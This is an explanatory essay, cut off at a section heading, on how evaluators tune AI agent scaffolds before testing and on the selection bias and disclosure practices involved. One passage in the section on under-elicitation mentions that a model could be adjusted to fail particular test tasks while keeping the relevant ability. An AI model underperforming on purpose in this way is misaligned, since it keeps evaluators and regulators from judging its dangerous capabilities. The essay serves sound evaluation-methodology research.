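# Disclosing how AI agents were tuned before evaluation: variants tried, tuning data and frozen scaffolds

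## How an agent is tuned before a test, and what a report can disclose about it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model receives a task, issues a command (such as listing the files in a folder), gets the output, and issues the next command, until it submits an answer or uses up its budget. Developers, government institutes and academic groups test agents on sets of tasks, such as repairing software, breaking into a practice network or analysing a dataset, and publish the share that the agent solves. That share depends on both the model and its scaffold, which some authors call a harness. The scaffold consists of the prompts, the tools, the code that decides how much of its earlier work the model sees, and the control code that runs the loop. The same model can score quite differently in another scaffold, so evaluators usually work on the scaffold before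 they publish a score.

Elicitation is work done after training to bring out what a model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists common techniques: writing prompts that encourage planning, giving the model a command line or internet access, generating several answers and picking the best, and having several copies of the model criticise each other. METR, which measures what AI models can do autonomously, also includes fine-tuning, a small amount of further training. A configuration is one complete setting of model version, prompt, scaffold, sampling settings (how much randomness enters the model's output) and budget. A configuration search means trying several configurations, by hand or by program, and keeping one.

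### From a failed first run to a score

Suppose an evaluator has a new model and 50 command-line tasks. Her first configuration gives the model a short prompt, a command line and a budget of one million tokens (words or pieces of words) per task. It solves 9 tasks. She reads the transcripts, which record each step of what the model wrote and what the tools returned. In a dozen of them, her own code has cut off the end of the task instructions. In others, the model waits for a human who isn't there to approve its plan, or submits an unchecked answer with most of the budget unused. METR called failures like these "spurious" in its 2024 guidelines. They can change a score a great deal but have little to do with ability, and an evaluator can fix them with little effort.

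She repairs the bug, and the agent solves 14. She then writes four versions of a prompt that tells the agent to ask no questions and to test all its work before submitting, runs all four, and keeps the one that solves 18. Adding a file-editing tool raises the count to 20. Doubling the token budget lets the agent finish some of the longer tasks, and it solves 22. Finally, she tries two ways of handling memory. The agent solves 21 tasks when the model summarises its earlier steps, and 24 when her code deletes old tool output. She keeps the second method and reports 48%.

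She tried ten configurations to get that score. Much of the improvement is real, since a score from an agent that never saw its full instructions would not be a fair measure of it, but some may not be. The model's choices vary from run to run, so two runs of the same configuration can easily differ by two tasks in fifty, and the last step from 22 to 24 could be luck. If she designed the file editor after watching the agent fail on three particular files, it will help with those files but perhaps with little else. Both effects are forms of selection bias, the part of a best score that comes from picking the configuration that was luckiest on, or best fitted to, the same tasks used to measure it.

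She could have divided her tasks first, using 20 as a tuning set to compare all ten configurations and choose one. She would then run that configuration once on the other 30. Those 30 would be a held-out test set, and because they played no part in the tuning, none of her choices could favour them. Evaluators call a configuration frozen when they fix it before the first run on the test set and change nothing afterwards. Testing on 30 tasks instead of 50 raises the standard error of a score near one half from about seven percentage points to about nine. More tasks would reduce the error, but good agent tasks are expensive to build.

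### What a full description can leave out

Suppose the report contains this sentence: "We tested model version 2.1 with the prompt in Appendix B, a command line, a file editor, deletion of old tool output, temperature 1.0 and two million tokens per task; it solved 48% of the 50 tasks." This describes the final configuration completely, and if the code is also public, another team can rebuild the agent exactly.

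The report could add a second sentence, "We chose this configuration as the best of ten that we had compared on the same 50 tasks." A reader could not have guessed this from the first sentence, because an evaluator who wrote the configuration in one morning and ran it once could have published that sentence too. The second sentence briefly summarizes the search history, the record of what configurations the evaluator tried, on which tasks, and with what results.

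Another team also cannot recover the tuning history by repeating the test. If they rerun the published agent on the same 50 tasks, a score that was partly due to a lucky run will tend to fall, and they will notice. But a file editor that suits three of those tasks will suit them again. Only fresh tasks or a plain statement from the evaluator about how she tuned the agent would expose that part of the bias.

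Under these proposals, evaluators would disclose how many configurations they tried, which tasks they used to choose among them, and whether they froze the configuration before the test. Readers need to interpret these disclosures together. Choosing the best of five configurations on the test tasks biases the test score, whereas choosing the best of 200 on a separate tuning set and running it once, frozen, on the test set does not. A large number of configurations is therefore not a concern unless the evaluator compared them on the test tasks. Freezing the configuration also does little to prevent bias if the evaluator has already tuned it on those tasks.

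### Too high or too low

If the evaluator had stopped after her first run, she would have misled her readers in the opposite direction. They would have blamed the model for a low score that a fault in her code partly caused. This is called under-elicitation, where a model scores lower than it could because too little effort went into the configuration.

Whether an inflated score or a low one does more harm depends on how the score will be used. A firm choosing a coding agent loses money if the score is inflated. A developer or government deciding whether a model could help someone attack a computer network has more to fear from a low score, which may lead to a dangerous model being released without safeguards. An inflated score would at worst lead to unnecessary precautions. METR's guidelines give reasons to expect that outsiders will find abilities the evaluator missed. Anyone who steals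 a model or downloads an open one can fine-tune it, and the users of a widely deployed model will collectively try many prompts and tools. The guidelines also raise the possibility that a developer has adjusted the model to fail the particular test tasks while keeping most of the relevant ability, which active elicitation makes harder to get away with. The AI Security Institute cites research that estimates the gains from elicitation to be comparable to those from five to twenty times more training computation.

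Tuning on the test tasks is justified for some safety claims. One genuine success under the tenth configuration is good evidence that a model can do a certain thing at all, since an attacker can also try ten configurations. But the same search distorts the evidence for a claim that the agent solves 48% of tasks of this kind. And if the developer's next model gets three configurations instead of ten, a comparison of the two scores reflects the evaluator's effort as well as the models' abilities.

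A search history helps readers correct for both errors. They should discount the score somewhat if the evaluator compared ten configurations on the test tasks, and suspect that the model can do more if she ran only one and never opened a transcript.

### Precedents in psychology and machine learning

Psychologists have faced a related problem. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed how much undisclosed flexibility in collecting, analysing and reporting data raises the rate of false positives, which are findings of an effect where there is none. A later review, *Psychology's Renaissance* (Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn, 2017), described the simulation behind this result, which consisted of 15,000 studies on data that contained no effect. With one fixed analysis, 5% of such studies reach statistical significance by chance. If a researcher takes one liberty,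 such as choosing between two outcome measures or adding ten participants per group after a first look at the data, the figure rises to roughly 8 to 13%. With all four of the liberties in the simulation, it rises to 61%.

Nelson and colleagues called disclosure of all measures, manipulations and exclusions the bare minimum defence. They considered the cure to be pre-registration, in which researchers write a time-stamped plan of analysis before they analyse any data. Publishing a search history resembles disclosure, and freezing a configuration resembles pre-registration. The parallel is imperfect because a better prompt makes a better agent, whereas dropping an inconvenient measure does not make a hypothesis true. Evaluators therefore have a legitimate reason to keep searching that psychologists lacked.

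Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, describe a subtler form of the problem. A statistical test can be written as *T*(*y*; *φ*), where *y* is the data and *φ* is the set of analysis choices, such as which participants to exclude and which groups to compare. In a pre-registered study, the researcher settles *φ* before seeing *y*. In a "fishing expedition", the researcher computes many tests and reports the best. Gelman and Loken thought that most of their colleagues instead computed *T*(*y*; *φ*(*y*)). They ran one analysis, but its details depended on the data, and different data would have led them to a different and equally reasonable one. Researchers may not notice that they are making a choice, but the p-value, which is supposed to give the chance of a result at least that extreme if there were no effect, is still wrong.

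An evaluator who reads transcripts from the test tasks and makes each repair that looks obviously right is in much the same position. She may never have compared two versions, but she wrote each line of her prompt to fix a failure on a test task. Gelman (2016) made a similar point in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, a comment on a statement by the American Statistical Association. The association wanted researchers to disclose how many analyses they had conducted, and which. Gelman agreed but said this was not enough, because a valid p-value also depends on the analyses they would have run on other data. For agents, this is a reason not to rely on the number of configurations alone. Disclosing which tasks guided the choice would reveal the evaluator's repairs even if she produced only one configuration, which the number would not.

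In machine learning, the argument was at first about hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training a model, such as the learning rate. In 2019 NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, required authors to submit a reproducibility checklist with their papers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reprints the checklist, on which authors had to state whether their papers gave the range of hyperparameters considered, the method for selecting the best ones, the exact number of evaluation runs, and the split of the data into training, validation and test sets. Validation data serve the same purpose for a trained model as a tuning set does for an agent. Thirty-four percent of reviewers found the answers useful. Pineau and colleagues acknowledged that they had no conclusive evidence that the checklist improved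 papers, and they left open how accurately authors had filled it in.

How rarely researchers had disclosed their searches until then is clear from a count by Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*. They drew 50 experimental papers at random from EMNLP 2018, a conference on language processing:

| Item in the paper | Share of the 50 papers |
|---|---|
| Division into training, validation and test data | 92% |
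| At least some of the best hyperparameter values | 74% |
| Search strategy | 14% |
| Number of hyperparameter trials | 10% |
| Bounds of the search | 8% |

Most authors gave at least part of the final configuration, and about one in ten gave the size of the search. Dodge and colleagues also showed that which method looks better can depend on that size. On one text-classification task, logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had higher expected accuracy than a neural network when each got fewer than ten trials, but the neural network overtook it with more. They proposed that authors publish a curve showing the expected value of max(*V*₁, …, *V*ₙ) for each number of trials *n*, where *V*ᵢ is the validation score of the *i*-th randomly drawn setting. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimator used for this curve was biased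 and tended to be too low, and they supplied an unbiased one. The checklist of the Association for Computational Linguistics, reprinted in *NLP Reproducibility For All* (2023), still includes simpler requests for the exact number of training and evaluation runs, the bounds for each hyperparameter, and the method of choosing among values.

By 2021 researchers were also tuning prompts. They were reporting that language models could learn a task from a handful of examples in the prompt, an ability called few-shot learning. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) objected that many of these researchers had used far more examples, outside the prompt, to choose its wording. Other researchers claimed to have used no such examples to set their hyperparameters, which Perez and colleagues found hard to believe because the methods were so elaborate.

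To measure the difference, Perez and colleagues tested nine models on 41 types of factual question, with about a dozen candidate prompts for each type. Two standard selection methods were used to choose a prompt from only five examples. The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 percentage points lower, on average, than the best prompt, which takes many additional labelled examples to identify, and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. Perez and colleagues call the additional examples "held-out", but in the sense used above they belong to a tuning set, because they guided the choice. The models were GPT-3 and its smaller predecessors, which are now obsolete, so the percentages should not be applied to present-day agents. The complaint still applies well enough. Part of what looked like a model's ability to learn from five examples came from people using many more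 to choose the prompt.

Full pre-registration protocols for AI evaluation are recent. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators register their goals, design and plan in advance, then document and justify every departure from the plan. The plan is not binding, and evaluators may go back a stage when an earlier choice turns out badly. Agent evaluations need this flexibility because evaluators can find problems that no plan would have foreseen. For example, an evaluator who sees from the transcripts that her own code was cutting off the task instructions is right to fix it.

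## Why trying many configurations biases a score

Selection bias inflates the best configuration's score even when nobody cheats. The size of the bias depends on how many tasks there are, how many configurations the evaluator tries, and how similar the configurations are.

### Twenty equally good configurations

Suppose a laboratory tries 20 equally good configurations on the same 50 tasks. Each has a true success rate of 40%, meaning it would solve 40% of an endless supply of such tasks. On average, a configuration would solve 20 of the 50, but luck will usually push the result a little above or below that. If every attempt is an independent draw with a 40% chance of success, the standard error of one score is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or about 6.9 percentage points, so scores of 34% and 46% would both be unremarkable.

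The laboratory reports only the highest of its 20 scores. The largest of 20 independent draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) averages about 1.87. The laboratory's scores roughly follow a bell curve with mean 40% and standard deviation 6.9 points, so the highest should be near 40 + 1.87 × 6.9, or 53%, for an agent that really solves 40%.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents search for better aircraft wings, explains that a search that keeps the top scorer selects for large positive errors as much as for true quality. In the laboratory's case, quality does not differ, so the search selects only for errors.

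The same calculation gives a bias of *σκ* for any number of configurations *K*, where *σ* is the standard error and *κ* is the expected maximum of *K* standard normal draws. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give *κ* as 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen.

| Configurations tried | *κ* | Bias with 50 tasks | Bias with 500 tasks | Bias with 50 tasks, scores correlated at 0.75 |
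|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.9 points | 1.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 7.1 points | 2.3 points | 3.6 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 12.9 points | 4.1 points | 6.5 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 17.4 points | 5.5 points | 8.7 points |

The first few configurations add most of the bias. Trying four produces more than half the bias of trying twenty, and going from twenty to a hundred adds less than five points. The bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so using ten times as many tasks cuts it to a little under a third of its size.

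The last column drops the assumption that the scores are independent, which is rarely true of configurations tested on the same tasks. If the 50 tasks happen to be easy ones, all 20 scores will be too high together. Because this shared error affects every configuration equally, only the error specific to each configuration influences which one wins. If every pair of scores has correlation *ρ*, that specific error has a standard deviation of *σ*√(1 − *ρ*). At a correlation of 0.75, this is half of *σ*, so the bias halves and the best score should come out between 46 and 47%. The shared error still moves all the scores up or down by about six points, but on average it cancels out.

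These figures assume that the tasks are a random sample of the kind of task the score is supposed to represent. They also assume that the normal curve is a fair approximation, which it is here, since an exact binomial calculation for 20 independent scores on 50 tasks also gives 53%. Finally, they assume that the laboratory wrote all 20 configurations before it saw any score. Evaluators seldom do this, and the consequences are discussed below.

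Hu and Tang measured the bias in a real search. They had small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions, and kept a rewrite whenever it scored higher on a selection set. They also scored the resulting instructions on 600 held-out items. In the pre-registered part of the study, the final score on the selection set was 13 to 20 points above the held-out score when the selection set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points above it when the set had 256. The study did not test agents, whose behaviour usually varies from run to run. Hu and Tang expect such variation to increase the bias to the extent that it adds noise to each candidate separately.

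### When some configurations really are better

Now suppose the laboratory's 20 configurations really differ, with true success rates that average 35% and have a standard deviation of 7 points. Luck adds variation with a standard deviation of nearly 7 points. Together, these give the scores a standard deviation of about 9.7 points, so the best of the 20 should again score near 53%, or 18 points above the average. Real differences account for just over half of the variance in the scores, and the same share of the winner's lead is real, so the chosen configuration's true success rate is about 44%.

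A reader who learns only that 53% was the best score among 20 configurations on 50 tasks can't tell whether the configurations were all equally good, so that tuning achieved nothing, or whether tuning found one nine points better than the typical one. Subtracting 13 points from the published score gives 40%, which is right in the first case but too low in the second, where the true score is 44%.

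Luck can also make the laboratory choose the wrong configuration. With true rates spread like this, the best of the 20 should have a true rate of about 48%. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing among treatments in randomized experiments, distinguishes two errors. The "selective" winner's curse is the gap between the reported score and the true rate of the chosen option, here 9 points (53 minus 44). The "global" winner's curse is the gap between the reported score and the true rate of the best option, here 5 points (53 minus 48). The chosen configuration also falls 4 points short of the best one, which is a mild case of under-elicitation because the search missed some of what the model could do.

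Hu and Tang found both real and illusory gains. When a newer Qwen model started from a one-sentence instruction, its held-out accuracy at classifying questions rose by 37 to 39 points, nearly all of it from the first rewrite of the instruction. When they restarted the procedure from an already competent instruction, with 16 selection items, the reported score rose by a further 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 2.2. The procedure was the same in both cases, and a reader given only the number of rewrites could not have told which gain was real.

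A frozen run on held-out tasks does reveal the difference, on average, because the winning configuration's luck doesn't carry over to new tasks. The laboratory's expected score is then 40% if all the configurations were equally good and 44% if they differed. To measure what the tuning gained, the laboratory should also run its starting configuration on the same tasks. Hu and Tang tried this with 64 unused items. It removed the average bias from the reported gain and reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. It cost about a tenth as much as the search.

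Publishing all 20 scores would be a partial substitute. Their standard deviation should be about 7 points if the configurations are equally good and nearly 10 if they differ as above, so a wide spread suggests real differences. But 20 scores give the standard deviation only to within about a sixth, so many readers couldn't tell whether the configurations differ.

### The price of holding tasks back

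Suppose the laboratory has only 50 tasks and holds back 12. The standard error of the frozen run is then √(0.4 × 0.6 / 12), or about 14 points, and a score of 40% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 to 68%. Only 38 tasks remain for tuning, which makes the laboratory's choice of configuration less reliable.

For 20 equally good configurations with independent scores, a frozen run on 12 held-back tasks is slightly less accurate than the best score on all 50 tasks. Its root-mean-square error, which combines bias and random variation, is 14.1 points, compared with 13.4 for the best score. Holding back 14 tasks would make the frozen run more accurate than the best score, and holding back 25 would reduce its error to under 10 points. If the scores are correlated at 0.75, the error of the best score on all 50 tasks is only about 9 points, and the laboratory would need to hold back about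 30 tasks to match it.

Readers still have good reasons to prefer the held-out score. They can work out its random error from the number of tasks, whereas the bias depends on a search they may know nothing about. Random errors also tend to cancel when readers compare many results, but selection bias raises all the scores, especially those from the most extensive searches. Statistical corrections also trade bias for variance. *Valuing Winners* points out that the common ones increase the variance of the estimate, sometimes so much that the experimenter can no longer tell whether the winner is worth using.

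Evaluators can make better use of a small task set by splitting it many times. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the evaluator first finish the search and freeze a shortlist of candidates. She then randomly splits a separate pool of tasks in half, weights the candidates by their scores on one half, and measures the result on the other. She does this for ten random splits and averages the results. The average score applies to the rule for choosing from the shortlist, not to any single configuration.

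They tested this with 11 open-weight models on multiple-choice questions in mathematics and law. The winner's own score was, on average, 1 to 3 points above their reference value. Some of that gap isn't selection bias, because the reference describes a rule that spreads its choice over the whole shortlist instead of always taking the winner. Using a single split did not always bring the estimate closer to the reference. On the law questions, with candidates from a random search, the single-split estimate was off by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 1.9 for the winner's own score.

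### The expected best score after *n* trials

The curve that Dodge and colleagues proposed takes little mathematics to derive. Let *V* be the tuning score of a configuration drawn at random from some fixed space of possibilities. The probability that one draw scores at most *v* is P(*V* ≤ *v*), so the probability that all *n* independent draws do is P(*V* ≤ *v*)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that they all score below *v* leaves the probability that the best score is exactly *v*. The expected best is then

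E[max(*V*₁, …, *V*ₙ)] = Σᵥ *v* · (P(*V* ≤ *v*)ⁿ − P(*V* < *v*)ⁿ).

Dodge and colleagues estimate the unknown probabilities from the trials already run. Suppose five random configurations scored 30, 36, 40, 40 and 50%. One trial gives 39.2% on average. With two trials, the chance that the best score is 50% is 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, and the chances for 40, 36 and 30% are 0.48, 0.12 and 0.04. The expected best score is therefore 42.7%, and another team that can run two trials should plan on that figure rather than 50%. For five trials the formula gives only 46.7%, although the best of the actual five was 50%, because it assumes draws with replacement, which can miss the top configuration. Tang and colleagues later corrected this downward bias.

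With such curves, a reader can compare two methods after the same number of trials, or estimate how much search produced a published result. Dodge and colleagues made such estimates for four models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The expected best accuracy matched the published figure after 2 random trials for the simplest model and 20 for the most elaborate. For a well-known question-answering model, it took 55 trials and 18 days on a graphics processor, and the original paper had disclosed no search.

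To draw the curve for an agent, a reader would need the tuning score of every configuration tried, including the failures, because they all affect its shape. The report would also have to describe the space of configurations, how the evaluator sampled from it and which tasks she used. Dodge and colleagues make no claims beyond the number of trials actually run, and the formula assumes random, independent draws. An evaluator who reads transcripts and improves her prompt after each trial breaks this assumption, because her tenth configuration depends on what she learned from the first nine. Dodge and colleagues call this kind of manual search the least reproducible, because different people make different decisions.

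The curve does not remove selection bias either, because *V* is a score on the tuning tasks and is partly luck. For the laboratory with 20 equal configurations, the curve would typically climb from 40% at one trial to around 53% at twenty, and a reader could mistake this for improvement from tuning. Zhang and colleagues define a quantity that avoids this problem, the expected score on fresh tasks of the configuration selected by a search with a given budget. For the same laboratory, it would stay at 40% however many configurations were tried. Estimating it, though, requires fresh tasks and, strictly speaking, several repetitions of the whole search.

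### How a held-out set wears out

If an evaluator's agent scores 38% on held-out tasks and she changes the prompt and runs them again, she has started to tune on those tasks. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why this is worse than testing many configurations chosen in advance. Statisticians can easily correct for the number of candidates if the list was fixed before anyone saw results. But when each new candidate depends on earlier results, the held-out data have helped to shape it, and the usual guarantees no longer apply.

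They demonstrated the effect on random data. Each item had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. An imaginary analyst used 10,000 items for training and 10,000 as a hold-out. She kept the attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in both sets and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy on the hold-out was over 63%. Even with 10,000 hold-out items, the score was inflated because she had already used those items to select the attributes.

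*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on the leaderboard of a machine-learning competition. A participant submits many random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above one half, and submits their majority vote. Each list she keeps agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small agreements. After *k* submissions on *n* items, the bias can grow in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). For candidates fixed in advance, the error grows much more slowly, in proportion to √(log *k* / *n*). An evaluator who tries many small prompt edits one at a time, then combines all those that seemed to help, unintentionally does something similar.

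Both teams tried to make a hold-out safe to reuse by revealing less about it. Under Blum and Hardt's Ladder, the organiser publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Thresholdout, the method from Dwork and colleagues, compares a result on the training data with the same result on the hold-out. If the two are close, the analyst sees only the training result. Otherwise she sees the hold-out result with random noise added, which uses up one of a fixed number of such answers. Once those run out, the program stops answering altogether.

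These methods were designed for thousands of items, and they do little for a benchmark of 50. Blum and Hardt's worst-case error for the Ladder grows with the cube root of log *k* / *n* for *k* submissions on *n* tasks, which is about 39 points for 20 submissions on 50 tasks, leaving out constant factors. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) estimates that keeping the error to at most *ε* takes on the order of 1/*ε*³ items for each participant's account, or about 8,000 for an error of five points. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the sample is small. Thresholdout has a similar difficulty. In their experiment, Dwork and colleagues treated differences below about 4 points as agreement, but with 12 held-out tasks a single task moves the score by about 8 points.

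For a small agent benchmark, then, the evaluator has little choice but to use the held-out tasks once or say how often she has used them. Keeping the tasks secret isn't enough to prevent overfitting. By 2024, the organisers of ARC Prize, a contest of abstract reasoning puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they then acknowledged a risk of overfitting, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026).

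### The re-tests of ImageNet and Kaggle

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same test sets for years, but some who looked for overfitting found surprisingly little. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues closely followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two widely used collections of labelled photographs. Models were less accurate on the new photographs but stayed in almost exactly the same order. Each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to more than one point on the new one, whereas overfitting would have made the later gains shrink. Their earlier paper, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), concluded that tuning on the test error had not led to overfitting on that dataset, and that the classifiers had trouble with natural variation in the images.

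*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) studied more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, where participants can submit entries repeatedly. During a competition, Kaggle ranks participants publicly on one part of the hidden data. It decides the final ranking on another part, which it uses only once. The study compared the two rankings and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting". *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes these results as deeply surprising, because the field had worried about reuse of test data for so long.

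*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots several exceptions, competitions in which public and private scores drifted well apart. In a contest on Higgs boson data with nearly 2,000 participants, the team that led the public ranking came eighth in the final one. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team had openly said it was "playing" the public leaderboard by adjusting parameters semi-automatically. The winner's first place, however, held up under later statistical tests.

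The re-tests are strong evidence against the view that reuse always ruins a test set. They are also consistent with the calculation for the invented laboratory, which predicts a small bias under their conditions. Blum and Hardt analysed a Kaggle contest in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions and the public part of the data had 3,600 items. For a success rate of 40%, the standard error on 3,600 items is 0.8 points, so even the best of 1,785 equally good and independent entries would score only about 3 points too high. The actual entries weren't independent, which would make the bias smaller. Blum and Hardt found that the top 50 scores were highly correlated, probably because the best teams used related classifiers that failed on much the same items. They also suggest that people who consult a leaderboard only to see whether a new entry is clearly better are in effect already following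 the Ladder's rule.

Most agent benchmarks don't meet the first of these conditions. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so the standard error is at most half a point, while many agent benchmarks have only a few dozen to a few hundred tasks. With 500 tasks and closely related configurations, the calculation gives a bias of about 2 points for the best of twenty. The re-tests offer some reassurance at that size, but not for a benchmark with 50 tasks.

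The second condition, that the candidates resemble one another, is partly met. Twenty versions of one prompt for the same model will tend to fail on the same hard tasks, but an agent's choices also vary between runs, which lowers the correlation between the versions' scores.

Agent evaluators also see much more of the test than a Kaggle participant, who gets back one number per submission. Dwork and colleagues prove that if all the earlier answers fit in *k* bits, the chance of a misleading result rises by a factor of at most 2ᵏ. A score on 50 tasks takes fewer than six bits. A transcript takes thousands of bits because it records every command the agent issued and every error it met, so an evaluator who reads one from a test task can fit her next prompt to that task far more closely than she could from a score. The finding that models keep their order also gives little reassurance to a reader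 who needs to know whether an agent solves 40% or 53% of dangerous tasks.

### What counts as one configuration

All of these calculations require the number of trials, which is hard to define in practice. An evaluator may correct a typing error, rewrite a paragraph of the prompt, run three tasks, stop halfway, change a tool and start again. She could count a morning of this work as one configuration or as fifteen. If she runs the same configuration twice and keeps the better score, she has selected on luck just as if she had tried two configurations, even though she would list only one.

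Automatic search leaves better records, but the number of configurations tried is still ambiguous. GEPA rewrites prompts and keeps the version with the best validation score. It first screens new versions on a few training examples and discards many of them. Hu and Tang ran it with a fixed budget of 2,250 scored attempts, and it ended with 91 candidates when each validation used 16 items and 9 when each used 256. They put the number of surviving candidates into their formula to predict the overstatement. Where the actual overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction, and they note that the survivors had already been through selection on the same validation items. For MIPROv2, which chooses from a pool of instructions that it writes at the start, the formula predicted too much in one setting, 9.0 points compared with the 5.5 they observed.

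The number of configurations tried is also a poor guide to bias when the variants are alike. With scores correlated at 0.75, 20 configurations produce a bias of 6.5 points, about as much as three or four independent ones. A laboratory that reports 200 tiny variations of one prompt may therefore have a less inflated score than one that reports five very different scaffolds. Readers who discounted scores by the count alone would penalise laboratories that keep careful records and reward those that undercount their variants.

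Researchers can also measure search by tokens or computing time instead of the number of configurations tried. Zhang and colleagues set tuning budgets of 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens, and Dodge and colleagues sometimes used computing time. Neither measure requires deciding what counts as a separate configuration, but both miss manual effort. Dodge and colleagues also warn that an equal number of trials doesn't make a comparison fair, because earlier experience with a familiar method may have narrowed its search space before the first counted trial.

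The most relevant unit for selection bias is probably any occasion when a result from the tuning tasks could influence what the evaluator did next. This includes every full run, and any partial run or repeat that she could have kept. A log of every version of the scaffold, with its score on each task, would record most of these occasions without anyone having to define a configuration. Readers could also use it to calculate how strongly the scores were correlated. The log would not show which transcripts she read between runs unless she noted the tasks they came from.

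## Experiments on how far scaffolds and selection move scores

To apply the calculations above to real agents, we need to know how much their configurations really differ and how much a score varies when the same configuration is run again. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) made limited measurements of both in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, using the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. In τ-bench, the agent talks with a customer, played by a second language model, and changes orders or bookings in a company's database.

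### Four scaffolds on the same fifteen tasks

τ-bench comes with four scaffolds. "Tool-calling" uses the command format that the model's provider supplies, and "few-shot" puts worked examples in the prompt. In "act" the model writes each action as plain text, and in "react" it writes out its reasoning before each action. Zhang and colleagues ran three models in each scaffold, once, on the same 15 retail tasks with the same simulated customer.

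| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6, tasks solved of 15 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| React | 8 | 7 | 6 |

GPT-4o shows the largest difference. It solved 10 tasks with tool-calling and 6 with react, a gap of 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues also repeated one of the twelve runs, Sonnet with tool-calling, without changing anything. Sonnet solved 13 tasks the second time instead of 11, which raised its score from 0.733 to 0.867.

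That rerun gives a rough idea of how much of the 0.267 gap could be noise. If a rerun typically changes the result on two tasks in fifteen, in either direction, a single run's score has a standard deviation of about one task. The best and worst of four equally good scaffolds would then differ by about two tasks on average, and the widest such gap among three models would average nearly three. The observed gap, which is the widest among three models, is four tasks, so luck could explain most of it. However, one rerun of one model is a poor basis for this estimate, and GPT-4o's scores may vary more or less between runs than Sonnet's.

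Comparing the results task by task leads to a similar conclusion. GPT-4o did better with tool-calling on six tasks and with react on two, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 29% of the time. Neither of the other models shows a significant difference alone, but react was the worst scaffold for all three. Pooling the three models gives 15 results in favour of the better scaffold and 5 in favour of react, a split that a fair coin would equal or exceed about 4% of the time. The 4% figure is too low, because the comparison singles out react after the results were known and the three models attempted the same tasks. React is probably worse on these tasks, but the experiment doesn't show by how much, and Zhang and colleagues offer their figures only as estimates.

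Nobody tuned these scaffolds on the 15 tasks for this experiment, so the experiment is mainly relevant to the effect of trying several configurations. An evaluator who ran all four scaffolds with Haiku and published only the best score would report 67%, while the four scores average 57%.

### What the scaffold does for the model

The choice of scaffold can affect scores far more than this when one scaffold does part of the task. In Zhang and colleagues' ComtradeBench, an agent has to fetch every page of a set of trade records from an unreliable data service, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the rest. In the original scaffold, ordinary code retries failed requests, turns the pages, removes the duplicates and submits the file. Seven models each ran one task five times with this scaffold, and all submitted identical, perfect files. When Zhang and colleagues left those steps to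 the models, four still had perfect scores, GPT-4o averaged 0.40, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored zero.

Before treating such a score as a fact about the model, a reader needs to know which steps the scaffold took over. A full description of the final configuration would include this information, which the number of configurations tried would not reveal.

GPT-4o's failures also show how a small change to the prompt can move a score. In all 30 runs of the same task, it first requested page 0, although the service numbers its pages from 1. In 14 runs it eventually requested page 1 and solved the task. In the other 16 it repeated the request for page 0 four to nine times, then submitted an empty file. An evaluator who read these transcripts could add a sentence to the prompt saying that pages start at 1, and the success rate would probably rise from about half to nearly all. That change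 would be fair if the score supports a claim about cleaning data, but it would spoil a test of whether the agent recovers from its own errors. Readers would know that the added sentence came from failures on the test task only if the evaluator disclosed the tuning data.

The same paper shows that pre-registration can keep researchers from choosing a more convenient scorer later but also commit them to a faulty one. Zhang and colleagues had registered a plan to test whether steadily worsening faults hurt agents more than constant faults of the same average severity. Their first run, which they disclosed had departed from the plan, found no effect. A second run followed the plan and confirmed the effect for GPT-5 (difference 0.011, p = 0.034). But the submitted records were equally correct under both kinds of fault, and the difference came entirely from parts of the scoring program that never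 compare the records with the truth.

### A scaffold gap that came from the grader

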